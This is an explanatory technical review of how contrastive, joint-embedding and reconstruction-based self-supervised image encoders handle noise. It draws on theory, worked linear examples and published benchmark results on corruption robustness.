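The proof shows that the output of any encoder that minimises the objective contains all of the content and depends on nothing else. It first constructs one encoder that reaches the minimum by recovering the content and rescaling it to fill the output range evenly. This encoder has perfect alignment and the highest possible entropy, so any other minimiser must have both. If a minimiser's output depended on style anywhere, some style changes would alter it, and alignment would no longer be perfect. Because the outputs are spread evenly, the encoder also cannot have merged different contents.

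The theorem allows style to depend on content. In simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues generated data with five content and five style variables, trained an encoder with InfoNCE, and measured how well a regression could predict each group from the representation, using R², where 1 means perfect prediction.

| Chance of each style variable changing | Correlations within each group | Style depends on content | R² for content | R² for style |
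|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no | no | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | no | no | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | yes | no | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | yes | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovered the content every time, but in the last row most of the style was predictable too. Some of this is unavoidable when content partly determines style, because any representation that contains the content also predicts the style. If most photographs of owls are grainy because people take them at night, a representation that identifies owls will also predict grain, however well training has removed the grain itself.

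What the encoder keeps also depends on the size of its output. It kept only a mixture of the content when it had fewer output coordinates than there were content variables, and when it had more, it used the spare ones for some of the style, which raises entropy. A standard encoder has about 2,000 output coordinates, but nobody knows how many content variables real photographs have.

Real augmentations also act on pixels, not on hidden variables. To test how much this matters, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of 3D object with known colours, positions and rotations. When they made the second view by changing hidden variables directly, a linear classifier could always identify the object from the representation. When they used ordinary augmentations, small crops alone gave 14% accuracy, which is chance for seven classes, while the background colour was perfectly predictable.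 Every crop of an image contains the same background colour, so the encoder could match views by that alone. Adding colour distortion to the crops raised accuracy to 100%.

The theorem therefore leaves many questions about deep networks unanswered. It assumes unlimited data and training that finds the global optimum. It also defines content as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, so noise that no augmentation alters counts as content, even if an engineer would call it a nuisance.

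### A signal under unequal noise

A second theoretical argument compares contrastive training with reconstruction. Ji, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning*, model an input as d measurements that contain a few underlying signals plus noise:

$$x = U^{\star}z + \xi, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\xi) = \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1^2,\dots,\sigma_d^2)$$

Here z holds the r signals, and U* spreads each of them over many measurements. The noise ξ is independent across measurements, but some measurements are noisier than others. The aim is to recover the directions in U*.

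Both encoders in the comparison are linear. A linear autoencoder, which compresses the input and then reconstructs it, is equivalent to principal component analysis and keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Random masking creates the contrastive encoder's two views by splitting the measurements at random into two halves. Each view contains one half, with zeros elsewhere.

A small example shows why the results differ. Suppose one signal adds 1 to the variance of each of four measurements and 1 to the covariance of every pair, while the noise variances are 1, 1, 1 and 9. The covariance matrix of the data is on the left:

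$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1&1\\1&2&1&1\\1&1&2&1\\1&1&1&10\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&1\\1&0&1&1\\1&1&0&1\\1&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The autoencoder keeps the leading direction of the left-hand matrix, about (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.97), so it mostly copies the noisiest measurement. In the contrastive case, no measurement appears in both views, so only covariances between different measurements can help match the views. This removes the diagonal, which contains all of the noise, and leaves the right-hand matrix. The leading direction of that matrix is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is exactly the signal.

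In general, deleting the diagonal also removes a little of the signal, but the loss is small when each signal is spread over many measurements. Ji and colleagues proved that, when the noise is strong enough relative to the signal, the autoencoder's error stays above a fixed fraction of the largest possible error, however much data it gets. With n training examples, the contrastive encoder's error is at most a constant times

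$$\frac{r^{3/2}}{d}\log d + \sqrt{\frac{dr}{n}}$$

which goes to zero when there are many measurements and many more examples than measurements. The same difference carries over to simple regression and classification tasks that use the representation.

Masking the autoencoder's inputs does not solve the problem, because it still has to restore each masked view, including the noise, and the masking doubles the weight of the diagonal relative to the rest of the matrix. A masked autoencoder such as MAE instead has to predict the hidden part of an image from the visible part. Independent noise in the hidden part is unpredictable, so the proof gives no reason to think that MAE would copy it. Van Assel and colleagues' thresholds for how well augmentations must match the noise give a more direct comparison of the two families.

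The assumption of independent noise matters at least as much as the linear encoders and the simplified loss, which compares average dot products and has no softmax. Sensor grain may be nearly independent from pixel to pixel, but fog changes neighbouring pixels together. Fog would appear in the off-diagonal entries of the matrix, so the contrastive encoder would treat it as signal.

### Which image frequencies survive

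Torralba and Weiss (2026) address photographs more directly than either of these models does. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, they calculate the best representation from the statistics of images. They treat an image as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies for fine detail. In natural photographs, the low frequencies are much stronger than the high ones. Their main assumption is that these statistics are the same everywhere in the image.

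For simple augmentations, the best representation measures the power at a limited set of frequencies and divides each by its usual power, so that all of them vary equally. Torralba and Weiss call this partial whitening. If the augmentations shift the image, change its brightness and contrast, and remove all detail above a cut-off frequency, all sets of frequencies below the cut-off are equally good, so training does not favour the frequencies that help to recognise objects.

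Adding noise to the views changes this. Uniformity favours sensitivity to weak frequencies, but noise obscures those most easily, so alignment favours strong ones. The best compromise for a network with one hidden layer is to concentrate on the middle of the range. An algorithm finds this compromise by dividing a fixed total sensitivity among the frequencies in small steps, each time adding to the frequency where it lowers the loss most. Many frequencies end up with none. The encoder becomes less sensitive to grain by ignoring the finest detail, so it also loses any content at those frequencies.

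Torralba and Weiss trained one-layer networks on three collections of real photographs and six of synthetic images, and the networks learned wave-shaped filters as predicted. But for most augmentations, the networks classified CIFAR-10 images about as well as a simple whitening formula that is not invariant to most of the transformations. Some of the benefit of augmentations may therefore come from a better-balanced representation of image frequencies rather than from learned invariance.

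The theory fits standard practice less well. With the usual strong augmentations, which include crops of random size and shape and nonlinear colour changes, the networks learned localised filters that the theory does not predict. The theory also replaces InfoNCE with a loss that matches it only when the representation has a Gaussian distribution, although the two losses gave nearly identical results in experiments. Deep networks can compute far more than the power at each frequency, so they could in principle remove grain without losing as much detail.

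### Noise that both views share

All of these arguments assume that the noise differs between views. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the noise stays the same. They made 17-frame videos of a dot moving in a square and added a distracting background of either random pixels or a CIFAR-10 photograph. The background either changed with every frame or stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos.

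An encoder represented each frame, and a second network predicted the next frame's representation from the current one and the dot's movement. The prediction and the actual representation formed the positive pair. The researchers trained the networks on a million videos with either the SimCLR or the VICReg loss, then tested whether a linear probe could locate the dot from the encoder's representations. The probe succeeded when the background changed but failed when it was fixed, even with settings tuned for each noise level. A reconstruction model located the dot in both cases, with backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot. When its settings were tuned only on clean videos, however, it failed on backgrounds of changing random pixels.

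The failure follows from the loss, which an encoder can minimize without representing the dot at all. An encoder that copies part of a fixed background predicts the next representation perfectly, because the background doesn't change. Backgrounds differ randomly between videos, so the copied values also vary widely and independently, which is all that the rest of VICReg's loss requires. Copying the background can also give SimCLR perfect alignment and uniformity.

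A second experiment replaced the background with two extra dots, each in its own colour channel. One dot moved according to known commands, one moved unpredictably, and one stayed still. The table gives the probe's typical error in locating each dot, in a square with sides of length 1:

| Method | Commanded dot | Unpredictable dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
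| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The matching methods represented the still dot and little else. They lost the commanded dot even though its movements were fully predictable, and VICReg located it less accurately than an untrained network. An encoder trained this way can therefore drop useful, predictable information if something easier is available. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on dashboard video might learn cloud patterns instead of traffic, but they tested only these toy videos.

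Predictability also doesn't fully determine which features an encoder keeps. Levy (2026) argues in *Predictive Closure* that an unpredictable feature can survive if it helps to predict others. For example, nobody can predict from the image alone when a traffic light will change, but its colour helps to predict whether the cars will stop. In controlled experiments, unpredictable features became better represented when they helped to predict other features.

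Two views of a still photograph often share the noise that was already in the photograph. Overlapping crops of a grainy photograph contain some of the same grain, and even crops that don't overlap usually have the same overall graininess. Unless the augmentations disturb it, this grain resembles the shared watermark. That would fit the finding in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that encoders systematically record how a photograph was processed.

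### Easy features that crowd out useful ones

Keeping shared noise is harmful mainly because the encoder often loses other information, as Chen, Luo and Li (2020) found in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. In an experiment similar to the watermark example, they added channels to each image that held a random number in binary. The augmentations didn't change these channels, so both views carried the same number. On handwritten digits, a few bits made a linear probe's accuracy fall quickly. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the photograph completely.

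Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size did not prevent this problem, and a preliminary test also found it in BYOL, which uses no negative examples. The problem was much smaller in a variational autoencoder of the same size. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the picture as well as the number, so most of its loss remains if it represents only the number.

Chen, Luo and Li attribute the effect to uniformity, which stops rewarding new information once the encoder can tell the images in a batch apart. About 10 bits can distinguish 1,000 images. Each further bit requires a batch twice as large, so using 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images. Likewise, in the calculation at the start of this section, the encoder got nearly all of the available reward from the shared watermark before it had learned any digits.

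A meaningful feature, like noise, can stop a contrastive encoder from learning other features. Chen, Luo and Li also placed two digits on one canvas, the first always 20 pixels wide and the second between 20 and 80. When both were small, a probe on a SimCLR encoder recognised the first digit with 98.7% accuracy. When the second was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the first fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. A supervised encoder stayed at about 99%. Lowering SimCLR's temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the 20.3% to 39.9%, still far below 98.7%.

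Better optimisation would not necessarily help. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether or not it represents a given feature. They model each image as having several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. Copying any one of these features already gives perfect alignment and uniformity, so representing the others as well does not lower the loss. The proof assumes unlimited negatives and considers all possible encoders, and it does not predict which solution a deep network will learn.

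Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better and shape and texture worse. Colour was the easy feature, since a linear probe could already decode it from an untrained network. This suggests that a low training loss is poor evidence that an encoder has kept the content and dropped the noise.

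With lower temperatures, or negatives that closely resemble the anchor, the encoder represented shape and texture better but colour worse. Robinson and colleagues explain this with a second result, that the best encoder drops any feature the anchor shares with all its negatives. An engineer who knew about the shared watermark could therefore fill each batch with images that carry the same watermark, so that the encoder would have to use the digit to tell them apart. Drawing a new watermark for each view would have the same effect, but both remedies require knowing which feature is the noise.

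Robinson and colleagues' own method does not require that knowledge. During training, it shifts the vectors of positives and negatives to weaken whatever features the encoder currently uses to tell them apart, which pushes the encoder to learn others. The method reduced feature suppression and improved results on ordinary and medical images. However, it treats noise and content alike, so it could push an encoder that already relied on the digit to learn the watermark.

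## When does matching views handle noise better than reconstructing the input?

Matching views failed on the fixed video backgrounds that reconstruction handled, so it is not always the safer choice. Van Assel and colleagues showed that, for linear encoders, matching tolerates strong noise better than reconstruction does, but weak noise less well. They also showed that either method can fail if the augmentations don't disturb the noise enough.

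A laboratory might want an encoder that represents cell size, but photograph its cells under a lamp whose brightness drifts. Brightness is then a noise feature that carries over to both views of a photograph. The laboratory can add random brightness changes to its augmentations, and the theory gives how large those changes must be.

### The linear model

In the model, clean inputs x vary along k signal directions and nowhere else. The dataset contains corrupted inputs

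$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Gamma)$$

where the noise γ varies only along the remaining directions. Each input keeps its own γ throughout training, so its views share it. An augmentation then adds two more random terms, drawn anew for every view:

$$\tau(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x} + \theta + \alpha\gamma', \qquad \theta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Theta), \quad \gamma' \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Gamma)$$

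The term θ stands for ordinary augmentations, which may disturb both signal and noise. The term γ′ is a new sample from the same distribution as the noise in the data, and α sets its strength. In the laboratory, γ is the drift of the lamp and αγ′ is the added brightness change. At α = 0 the added change is zero, and at α = 1 it varies as much as the lamp does.

The encoder outputs k numbers. It succeeds if, with unlimited data, it keeps the same k signal directions it would have learned from clean inputs.

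Both families have exact solutions here. Let C be the covariance of the dataset and Σ = Θ + α²Γ the covariance that the augmentations add. The joint-embedding loss is the squared distance between two views, under the constraint that the k outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This constraint does the work of negative pairs. The reconstruction loss is the squared error of a linear decoder that restores x̃ from the encoding of an augmented copy. The optimal encoders are

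$$W = U\,Q_k^{\top}(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad E = T\,P_k^{\top}(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$$

for joint-embedding and reconstruction respectively, where U is any rotation and T any invertible matrix. The columns of Q_k are the k leading eigenvectors of (C+Σ)^{-1/2} C (C+Σ)^{-1/2}. Those of P_k are the k leading right singular vectors of C(C+Σ)^{-1/2}. The two encoders therefore differ mainly in how they rank directions.

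For a single direction, let v be the variance across the dataset and a the variance that the augmentations add. Joint-embedding ranks directions by v/(v+a), the share of the variance that comes from differences between inputs. Every output must have a total variance of 1, and only the part from the augmentations separates two views of the same input, so the loss is lowest in directions where that part is small. The size of v doesn't matter by itself, because the encoder rescales each output.

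Reconstruction ranks directions by v²/(v+a), the surviving share multiplied by the variance. The decoder has to restore the input in its original units, and using a direction reduces its squared error by v²/(v+a). If brightness varies far more than cell size, an encoder that drops brightness leaves a large error, even when brightness is useless to the laboratory.

### How much added noise each method needs

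Write s_i for the variance of signal direction i and t_i for the variance that ordinary augmentations add to it. For noise direction j, write g_j for the variance of the noise and b_j for the variance from ordinary augmentations. The lowest-ranked signal direction has a joint-embedding score of δ and a reconstruction score of η²:

$$\delta = \min_i \frac{s_i}{s_i+t_i}, \qquad \eta^2 = \min_i \frac{s_i^2}{s_i+t_i}$$

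Every noise direction must rank below it. With unlimited data, this happens exactly when α² exceeds the relevant threshold:

$$\alpha^2_{\text{JE}} = \max_j\Big[\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} - \frac{b_j}{g_j}\Big], \qquad \alpha^2_{\text{RC}} = \max_j\Big[\frac{g_j}{\eta^2} - \frac{b_j}{g_j} - 1\Big]$$

Suppose cell size has variance 1, and ordinary augmentations add variance of 0.25 to cell size and 0.05 to brightness. Then δ and η² are both 0.8. If brightness has variance 4, joint-embedding needs α² above 0.25 − 0.0125, or about 0.24. Reconstruction needs α² above 5 − 0.0125 − 1, or about 3.99. The standard deviation of the added brightness changes must therefore be at least about half that of the lamp's drift for joint-embedding, and about twice that for reconstruction.

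If brightness has variance 0.5, joint-embedding needs α² above 0.15. The formula for reconstruction gives −0.475, so it needs no added brightness changes at all. The scores show what happens in between. Cell size scores 0.800 under both methods, and an encoder with one output keeps whichever direction scores higher:

| Variance of brightness | α | Joint-embedding score of brightness | Reconstruction score of brightness |
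|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.988 | 3.951 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.792 | 3.168 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.741 | 0.370 |

Without added brightness changes, the joint-embedding encoder keeps brightness even when the variance of brightness is only half that of cell size, so reconstruction is the better choice in this case. As the noise gets stronger, though, the joint-embedding threshold never rises above 0.25, while the reconstruction threshold grows in proportion to the noise and is about 499 at a noise variance of 400.

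In the example, the thresholds cross where brightness and cell size have equal variance. In general, reconstruction has the lower threshold if every noise variance is below η²/δ, and joint-embedding does if every noise variance is above that value. Van Assel and colleagues' result doesn't establish which threshold is lower when some noise variances are below that value and others are above it.

Rearranged, the joint-embedding condition requires b_j/g_j + α² to exceed t_i/s_i for every pair of directions, so the augmentations must disturb each noise direction more, relative to its variance, than they disturb any signal direction. Cropping and recolouring may happen to do this, in which case no added noise is necessary. But an augmentation that adds equal variance a in every direction cannot do this when the noise is strong, because v/(v+a) rises with a direction's variance v. With such an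 augmentation, joint-embedding would also select the directions of largest variance.

Supervised learning doesn't need this condition. A linear model trained on labels gives brightness a weight that depends on the covariance between brightness and the label. If the two are unrelated, that covariance shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, whatever the augmentations. More photographs don't help a self-supervised encoder in this way, because they only make its estimates of the variances more precise and don't change how those variances rank, which was the problem. The supervised result requires noise that is independent of the label. If the laboratory had photographed all its diseased cells under a brighter lamp, a supervised model would use brightness too.

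### Tests on the linear model's own terms

Van Assel and colleagues first checked the formulas on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They reduced each image to 50 numbers, appended 50 numbers of artificial noise and computed the optimal linear encoders. They then measured how much a linear probe's loss differed between encoders fitted to the clean data and those fitted to the corrupted data.

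The supervised model closed the gap with either more data or better-aligned augmentations. Joint embedding needed a minimum alignment even under weak noise, but once it had that alignment, a thousandfold increase in the noise's maximum variance did little harm. Reconstruction closed the gap at any alignment under weak noise, but under strong noise it failed unless the alignment α was very large, even with more data.

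The same pattern appeared on two other image collections and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The single-cell result has limited relevance to biology because the noise there was also artificial. That noise lay in directions separate from the signal, as the theory assumes, whereas a real batch effect can alter the same genes that distinguish cell types.

### Deep networks on ImageNet-100

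A harder test used deep networks and ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Van Assel and colleagues applied three ImageNet-C corruptions and trained linear probes on MAE, DINO and BYOL. The table gives accuracy at severity 1 and severity 5, and the average over the three corruptions of the share of accuracy lost between them:

| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average drop |
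|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9% → 46.8% | 61.6% → 44.8% | 64.1% → 51.3% | 25.1% |
| DINO | 68.7% → 60.2% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7% → 58.7% | 67.2% → 56.4% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 12.4% |

The images were corrupted for pretraining, and according to the appendix, each image had the same corruption every time it was loaded. These figures therefore apply to encoders that learned from corrupted photographs. They don't show how well an encoder trained on clean photographs would handle noise at test time. That was the setup in the CIFAR-10 comparison, where DINO and MAE had almost equal relative drops.

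MAE is 4 to 6 points behind DINO at severity 1 and 13 to 14 points behind at severity 5. MAE's low starting accuracy can't explain its larger drop, because the gap would narrow if both models were simply falling towards chance accuracy.

Other differences between the methods might explain some of it. MAE and DINO both used a vision transformer, but BYOL used a ResNet-50. Each method also used its own default augmentations. Apart from masking, MAE's are essentially cropping and flipping, while DINO and BYOL also change colours and blur the image. In the theory's terms, these are different values of Θ, which can determine whether an encoder drops the noise. All three trained for 500 epochs, which may be short for MAE. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that reconstruction learns the features useful for recognition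 last, which is why masked autoencoders need long training.

DINO and BYOL also use no negative pairs, so the experiment supports matching views over reconstructing pixels but isn't evidence for contrastive losses in particular. The theory isn't specific to contrastive losses either, since its variance constraint most closely resembles VICReg.

Van Assel and colleagues compared a contrastive method, SimCLR, with supervised learning by training both on corrupted CIFAR-10 datasets with the same architecture and augmentations. As fog or frost corruption became more severe, SimCLR's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 40%, while the supervised network's stayed fairly stable. This agrees with the theory and is evidence against any general claim that contrastive training is the more robust choice when the training data are noisy.

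### Adding the right noise

If misaligned augmentations cause the problem, adding the dataset's own kind of noise to each view should help. Van Assel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 corruptions at five strengths, adding a mild version of each corruption to the augmentations. Under fog at strength 4, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 67.1%. Under the strongest fog, with foggy test images as well, VICReg's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 70.9%.

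SimCLR did best without added corruption for brightness and for spatter, which can cover parts of the object. Adding corruption improved SimCLR's accuracy in 67.5% of the 80 combinations, but this is weak evidence. The team tried two strengths of added corruption, and if a combination counts as improved whenever either strength beats none, chance alone would give about 67%. The size of the gains under fog is more convincing.

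An engineer can only add the right noise if they know what it is. In microscopy this is difficult, because the noise usually depends on the signal and is stronger in some parts of the brightness range than in others. Patil and Wang (2026), in *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation*, propose a way to learn it from the noisy images alone. Their method, SEANA, works in four steps:

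1. It learns a curve that stretches and compresses the brightness scale until the noise is about equally strong everywhere.
2. An off-the-shelf denoiser estimates the clean image on the new scale.
3. The software adds fresh Gaussian noise to the estimate, separately for each view.
4. It converts each view back to the original brightness scale.

Patil and Wang tested this on 32,266 real fluorescence images of single cells, in which the task is to identify the stage of the cell cycle. They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe:

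| Training views | SimCLR | VICReg | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.9% | 46.8% | 63.4% |
| Denoised on the new scale, no fresh noise | 47.3% | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| Denoised, fresh noise on the original scale | 74.2% | 73.3% | 46.5% |
| Full method | 75.5% | 74.4% | 75.7% |

Denoising alone barely helped SimCLR and VICReg, although it removes much of the noise. Patil and Wang suggest that these methods benefit from random variation between views, which denoising also removes. Another possible reason comes from the linear theory, in which a joint-embedding encoder ranks directions by the share that survives augmentation, not by size. Denoising shrinks the noise, but what remains is still the same in both views. In the laboratory example, cutting the variance of brightness from 4 to 0.5 lowered the threshold only from 0.24 to 0.15.

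The results for BYOL fit the theory less well. Fresh noise on the original scale raised SimCLR's accuracy by 27 points and lowered BYOL's by 17, even though both are versions of one joint-embedding objective in the theory. The way each method prevents collapse evidently affects how it responds to added noise.

SEANA assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it doesn't cover fog or structured detector artifacts, and its noise strength needs tuning for each dataset. Patil and Wang's results support the claim that joint-embedding needs aligned augmentations. But they did not apply SEANA to a reconstruction method, so their results add no evidence about how joint-embedding and reconstruction compare.

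### Masked autoencoders are a special case

The reconstruction model in Van Assel and colleagues' theory restores the whole input, including the visible parts, whereas MAE's loss is computed only on the hidden patches. *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) shows that this difference can be decisive when the noise is independent across measurements.

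They study a linear encoder with one output. Let r be the direction it keeps, C the covariance of the data and ρ the fraction of measurements that the mask hides. The part of the loss that favours one direction over another rewards

$$r^{\top} C\, r \quad\text{without masking,}\qquad \rho(1-\rho)\, r^{\top}\big(C - \operatorname{diag} C\big)\, r \quad\text{with masking.}$$

Masking removes the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which contains the independent noise. Splitting the measurements between two views has the same effect in Ji and colleagues' analysis of contrastive training. The masked loss also has a term that discourages the encoder from relying on noisy inputs.

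Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that the masked encoder at least partly recovers the signal once the number of training examples is a large enough multiple of the number of measurements. Under certain distributions of noise strength, the unmasked encoder's output becomes unrelated to the signal as both numbers grow in proportion, however large the multiple. Their proof of this difference requires noise strength to vary between measurements. When it is equal everywhere, their calculations give both encoders the same threshold for recovering the signal.

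In 2024, Balestriero and LeCun proved that masking can help a reconstruction method learn features useful for recognition, while additive Gaussian noise does not. Van Assel and colleagues' formula explains why this should hold for noise that is equally strong in every direction. Because v²/(v+a) rises with v, such noise never changes the order in which reconstruction ranks directions.

The case against plain reconstruction therefore doesn't apply to masked autoencoders when the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, though a masked encoder can benefit from predicting fog and blur. On ImageNet-100, however, MAE lost 27.3% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise and 27.9% under pixelation, when by this reasoning it should have coped much better with Gaussian noise than with other corruptions. The linear theory of masking may leave out something important about deep networks, or MAE's augmentations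 and training time may explain much of the drop in accuracy.

### What training learns first

Two objectives that would eventually lead to the same features may lead a network to learn them in a different order. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) studies this in deep linear networks by comparing a JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, with an MAE-style network. The JEPA predicts the representation of a target from the representation of an input, while the MAE-style network predicts the target itself. The version of JEPA studied uses no negative pairs and avoids collapse much as BYOL does.

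A feature's covariance λ measures how strongly its values in the input and the target vary together. Its regression coefficient ρ (unrelated to the masking fraction above) is λ divided by the feature's variance in the input. Noise in the input raises that variance, so it lowers ρ but doesn't change λ.

Let w be the strength with which an encoder of L layers represents a feature. Under Littwin and colleagues' assumptions, w changes during training according to

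$$\text{JEPA:}\quad \dot{w} = \lambda w^{3-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}w^3 \qquad\qquad \text{MAE:}\quad \dot{w} = \lambda w^{2-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}w^3$$

The equations differ only in one exponent. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the final strengths, ρ^L for JEPA and ρ^{L/(L+1)} for MAE. For a clean feature with ρ = 0.9 and a noisy one with ρ = 0.5, the final strengths with five layers are 0.59 and 0.03 in JEPA, and 0.92 and 0.56 in MAE. With a single layer, the JEPA strengths are 0.9 and 0.5, so most of JEPA's preference for clean features comes from depth.

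The two networks also learn features in different orders. Both tend to learn features with a high covariance (λ) first, but JEPA also favours a high regression coefficient (ρ), and does so more strongly as its encoder gets deeper. When Littwin and colleagues gave the features with the highest covariance the lowest regression coefficients, MAE still learned them in order of covariance, while JEPA learned them in the reverse order. If training is short, the two could end up with largely different features.

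This mechanism could make JEPA less sensitive to noise even without tailored augmentations, provided the noise is hard to predict. A fixed background has a ρ close to 1, so the same preference would favour it. Littwin and colleagues mention this vulnerability. A weakly represented feature isn't necessarily lost, since a linear probe can scale it up again. The analysis also assumes that the features are uncorrelated and that the weights start in a special arrangement, although simulations with ordinary random weights gave similar results. It is an open question whether SimCLR or other methods without self-distillation share the preference.

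### A wider encoder can keep both

Van Assel and colleagues' encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are signal directions, so it loses some signal for each noise direction it keeps. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) argue in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* that this kind of bottleneck explains much of reconstruction's poor performance.

*VJEPA* (2026) compares reconstruction and latent prediction on signals mixed with a strong distractor. It likens reconstruction to principal component analysis and claims that latent prediction will "ignore the noise regardless of its magnitude". Theory for linear models supports this claim only for noise that is harder to predict than the signal.

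Potapov and colleagues simulated a system with four hidden signal variables and four distractor variables, mixed into 20 measurements. They trained encoders with four outputs and tested whether a linear probe could recover the signal. As the distractor grew, the score of a variational autoencoder fell to zero while JEPA's stayed high. However, they had trained JEPA, but not the autoencoder, to predict the next time step. When they added the same kind of prediction to the autoencoder, its score no longer collapsed, though it typically reached only 10–20%. Random projections did better than either autoencoder.

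In a principal component analysis under strong noise, the first four components captured the distractor and performed about as badly as the autoencoder. Components five to eight captured the signal and outperformed JEPA. A reconstruction encoder with eight outputs instead of four would have captured both the distractor and the signal.

Potapov and colleagues used this to build an autoencoder with extra outputs. It reconstructs the measurements from all of them, and a trainable gate selects the four that best predict the next step. This model matched or outperformed JEPA across the noise levels, except for a problem when there was no distractor. The gate uses the same criterion as JEPA, predictability over time, so the result shows that a reconstruction loss need not prevent an encoder from separating signal from noise, but not that reconstruction alone is enough to separate them.

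It is unclear how far this applies to photographs, because Potapov and colleagues tested only a small linear system. A standard image encoder has hundreds or thousands of outputs, but photographs also contain far more than four kinds of irrelevant variation. Van Assel and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb based on what dominates the data. They argue that in text, the parts that vary most also carry most of the meaning, so reconstruction works well. In images and sensor readings, texture and measurement noise can dominate, which favours matching views.

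## Are contrastive encoders more stable than supervised ones when test images are corrupted?

For encoders that learned from clean photographs, the evidence is mixed. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* found that every joint-embedding ResNet-50 it tested lost a smaller share of its accuracy than two supervised ones. But *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (Islam, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that a contrastive encoder trained without labels did worse than a supervised one on ImageNet-C and also lost a larger share of its accuracy. The two tests differ in what the classifier learned from, and in both, the contrastive encoders had probably trained with stronger augmentations than the supervised ones.

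### Eleven frozen encoders

For the first of these tests, the researchers downloaded eleven published ResNet-50 encoders trained on clean ImageNet photographs, froze them, and ran a kNN probe on five other datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 show everyday objects and animals, while Cars and Aircraft require telling one model of car or plane from another. The researchers applied six distortions to each dataset: two changes of gamma, two rearrangements of tiles and two rearrangements of the pixels inside tiles.

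The table gives the average relative accuracy drop, first for all five datasets and then for two groups of them. The letters mark different published versions of one method.

| Encoder | Drop, all five | Drop, CIFAR and STL-10 | Drop, Cars and Aircraft | Clean accuracy, Cars and Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (a) | 39.8% | 35.9% | 45.6% | 33.6% |
| Supervised (b) | 40.7% | 37.1% | 46.2% | 37.9% |
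| SimCLR-v2 | 36.5% | 35.9% | 37.4% | 24.5% |
| MoCo-v2 (a) | 32.8% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 19.2% |
| MoCo-v2 (b) | 35.7% | 35.8% | 35.5% | 20.3% |
| BYOL | 35.6% | 33.8% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| SimSiam | 34.4% | 32.6% | 37.1% | 25.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 34.7% | 32.1% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 36.0% | 32.6% | 41.1% | 31.5% |
| SwAV (a) | 33.9% | 31.7% | 37.3% | 24.4% |
| SwAV (b) | 34.5% | 31.6% | 38.9% | 26.4% |

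Only SimCLR-v2 and the two MoCo-v2 encoders use negative pairs. On the CIFAR datasets and STL-10, SimCLR-v2 and MoCo-v2 (b) did no better than the first supervised encoder. Their lower overall averages come from Cars and Aircraft, where they were much less accurate to begin with. On Cars, SimCLR-v2's accuracy fell from 17.7% to an average of 10.1%, and the first supervised encoder's fell from 26.8% to 13.1%. The supervised encoder lost a larger share of its accuracy but was still more accurate.

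DeepCluster-v2, which trains an encoder to put both views of an image in the same cluster, allows a fairer comparison because it and the first supervised encoder had the same clean accuracy on Aircraft, 40.3%. With corrupted images, DeepCluster-v2's accuracy dropped by 38.9% and the supervised encoder's by 39.9%, so most of the advantage disappeared.

The evidence that methods without negative pairs are more stable is stronger on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, DeepCluster-v2 was slightly more accurate than the first supervised encoder on clean images (87.2% against 86.4%), and its lead grew on distorted ones (62.6% against 59.2%). Barlow Twins and SwAV also had clearly smaller drops in accuracy than either supervised encoder on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

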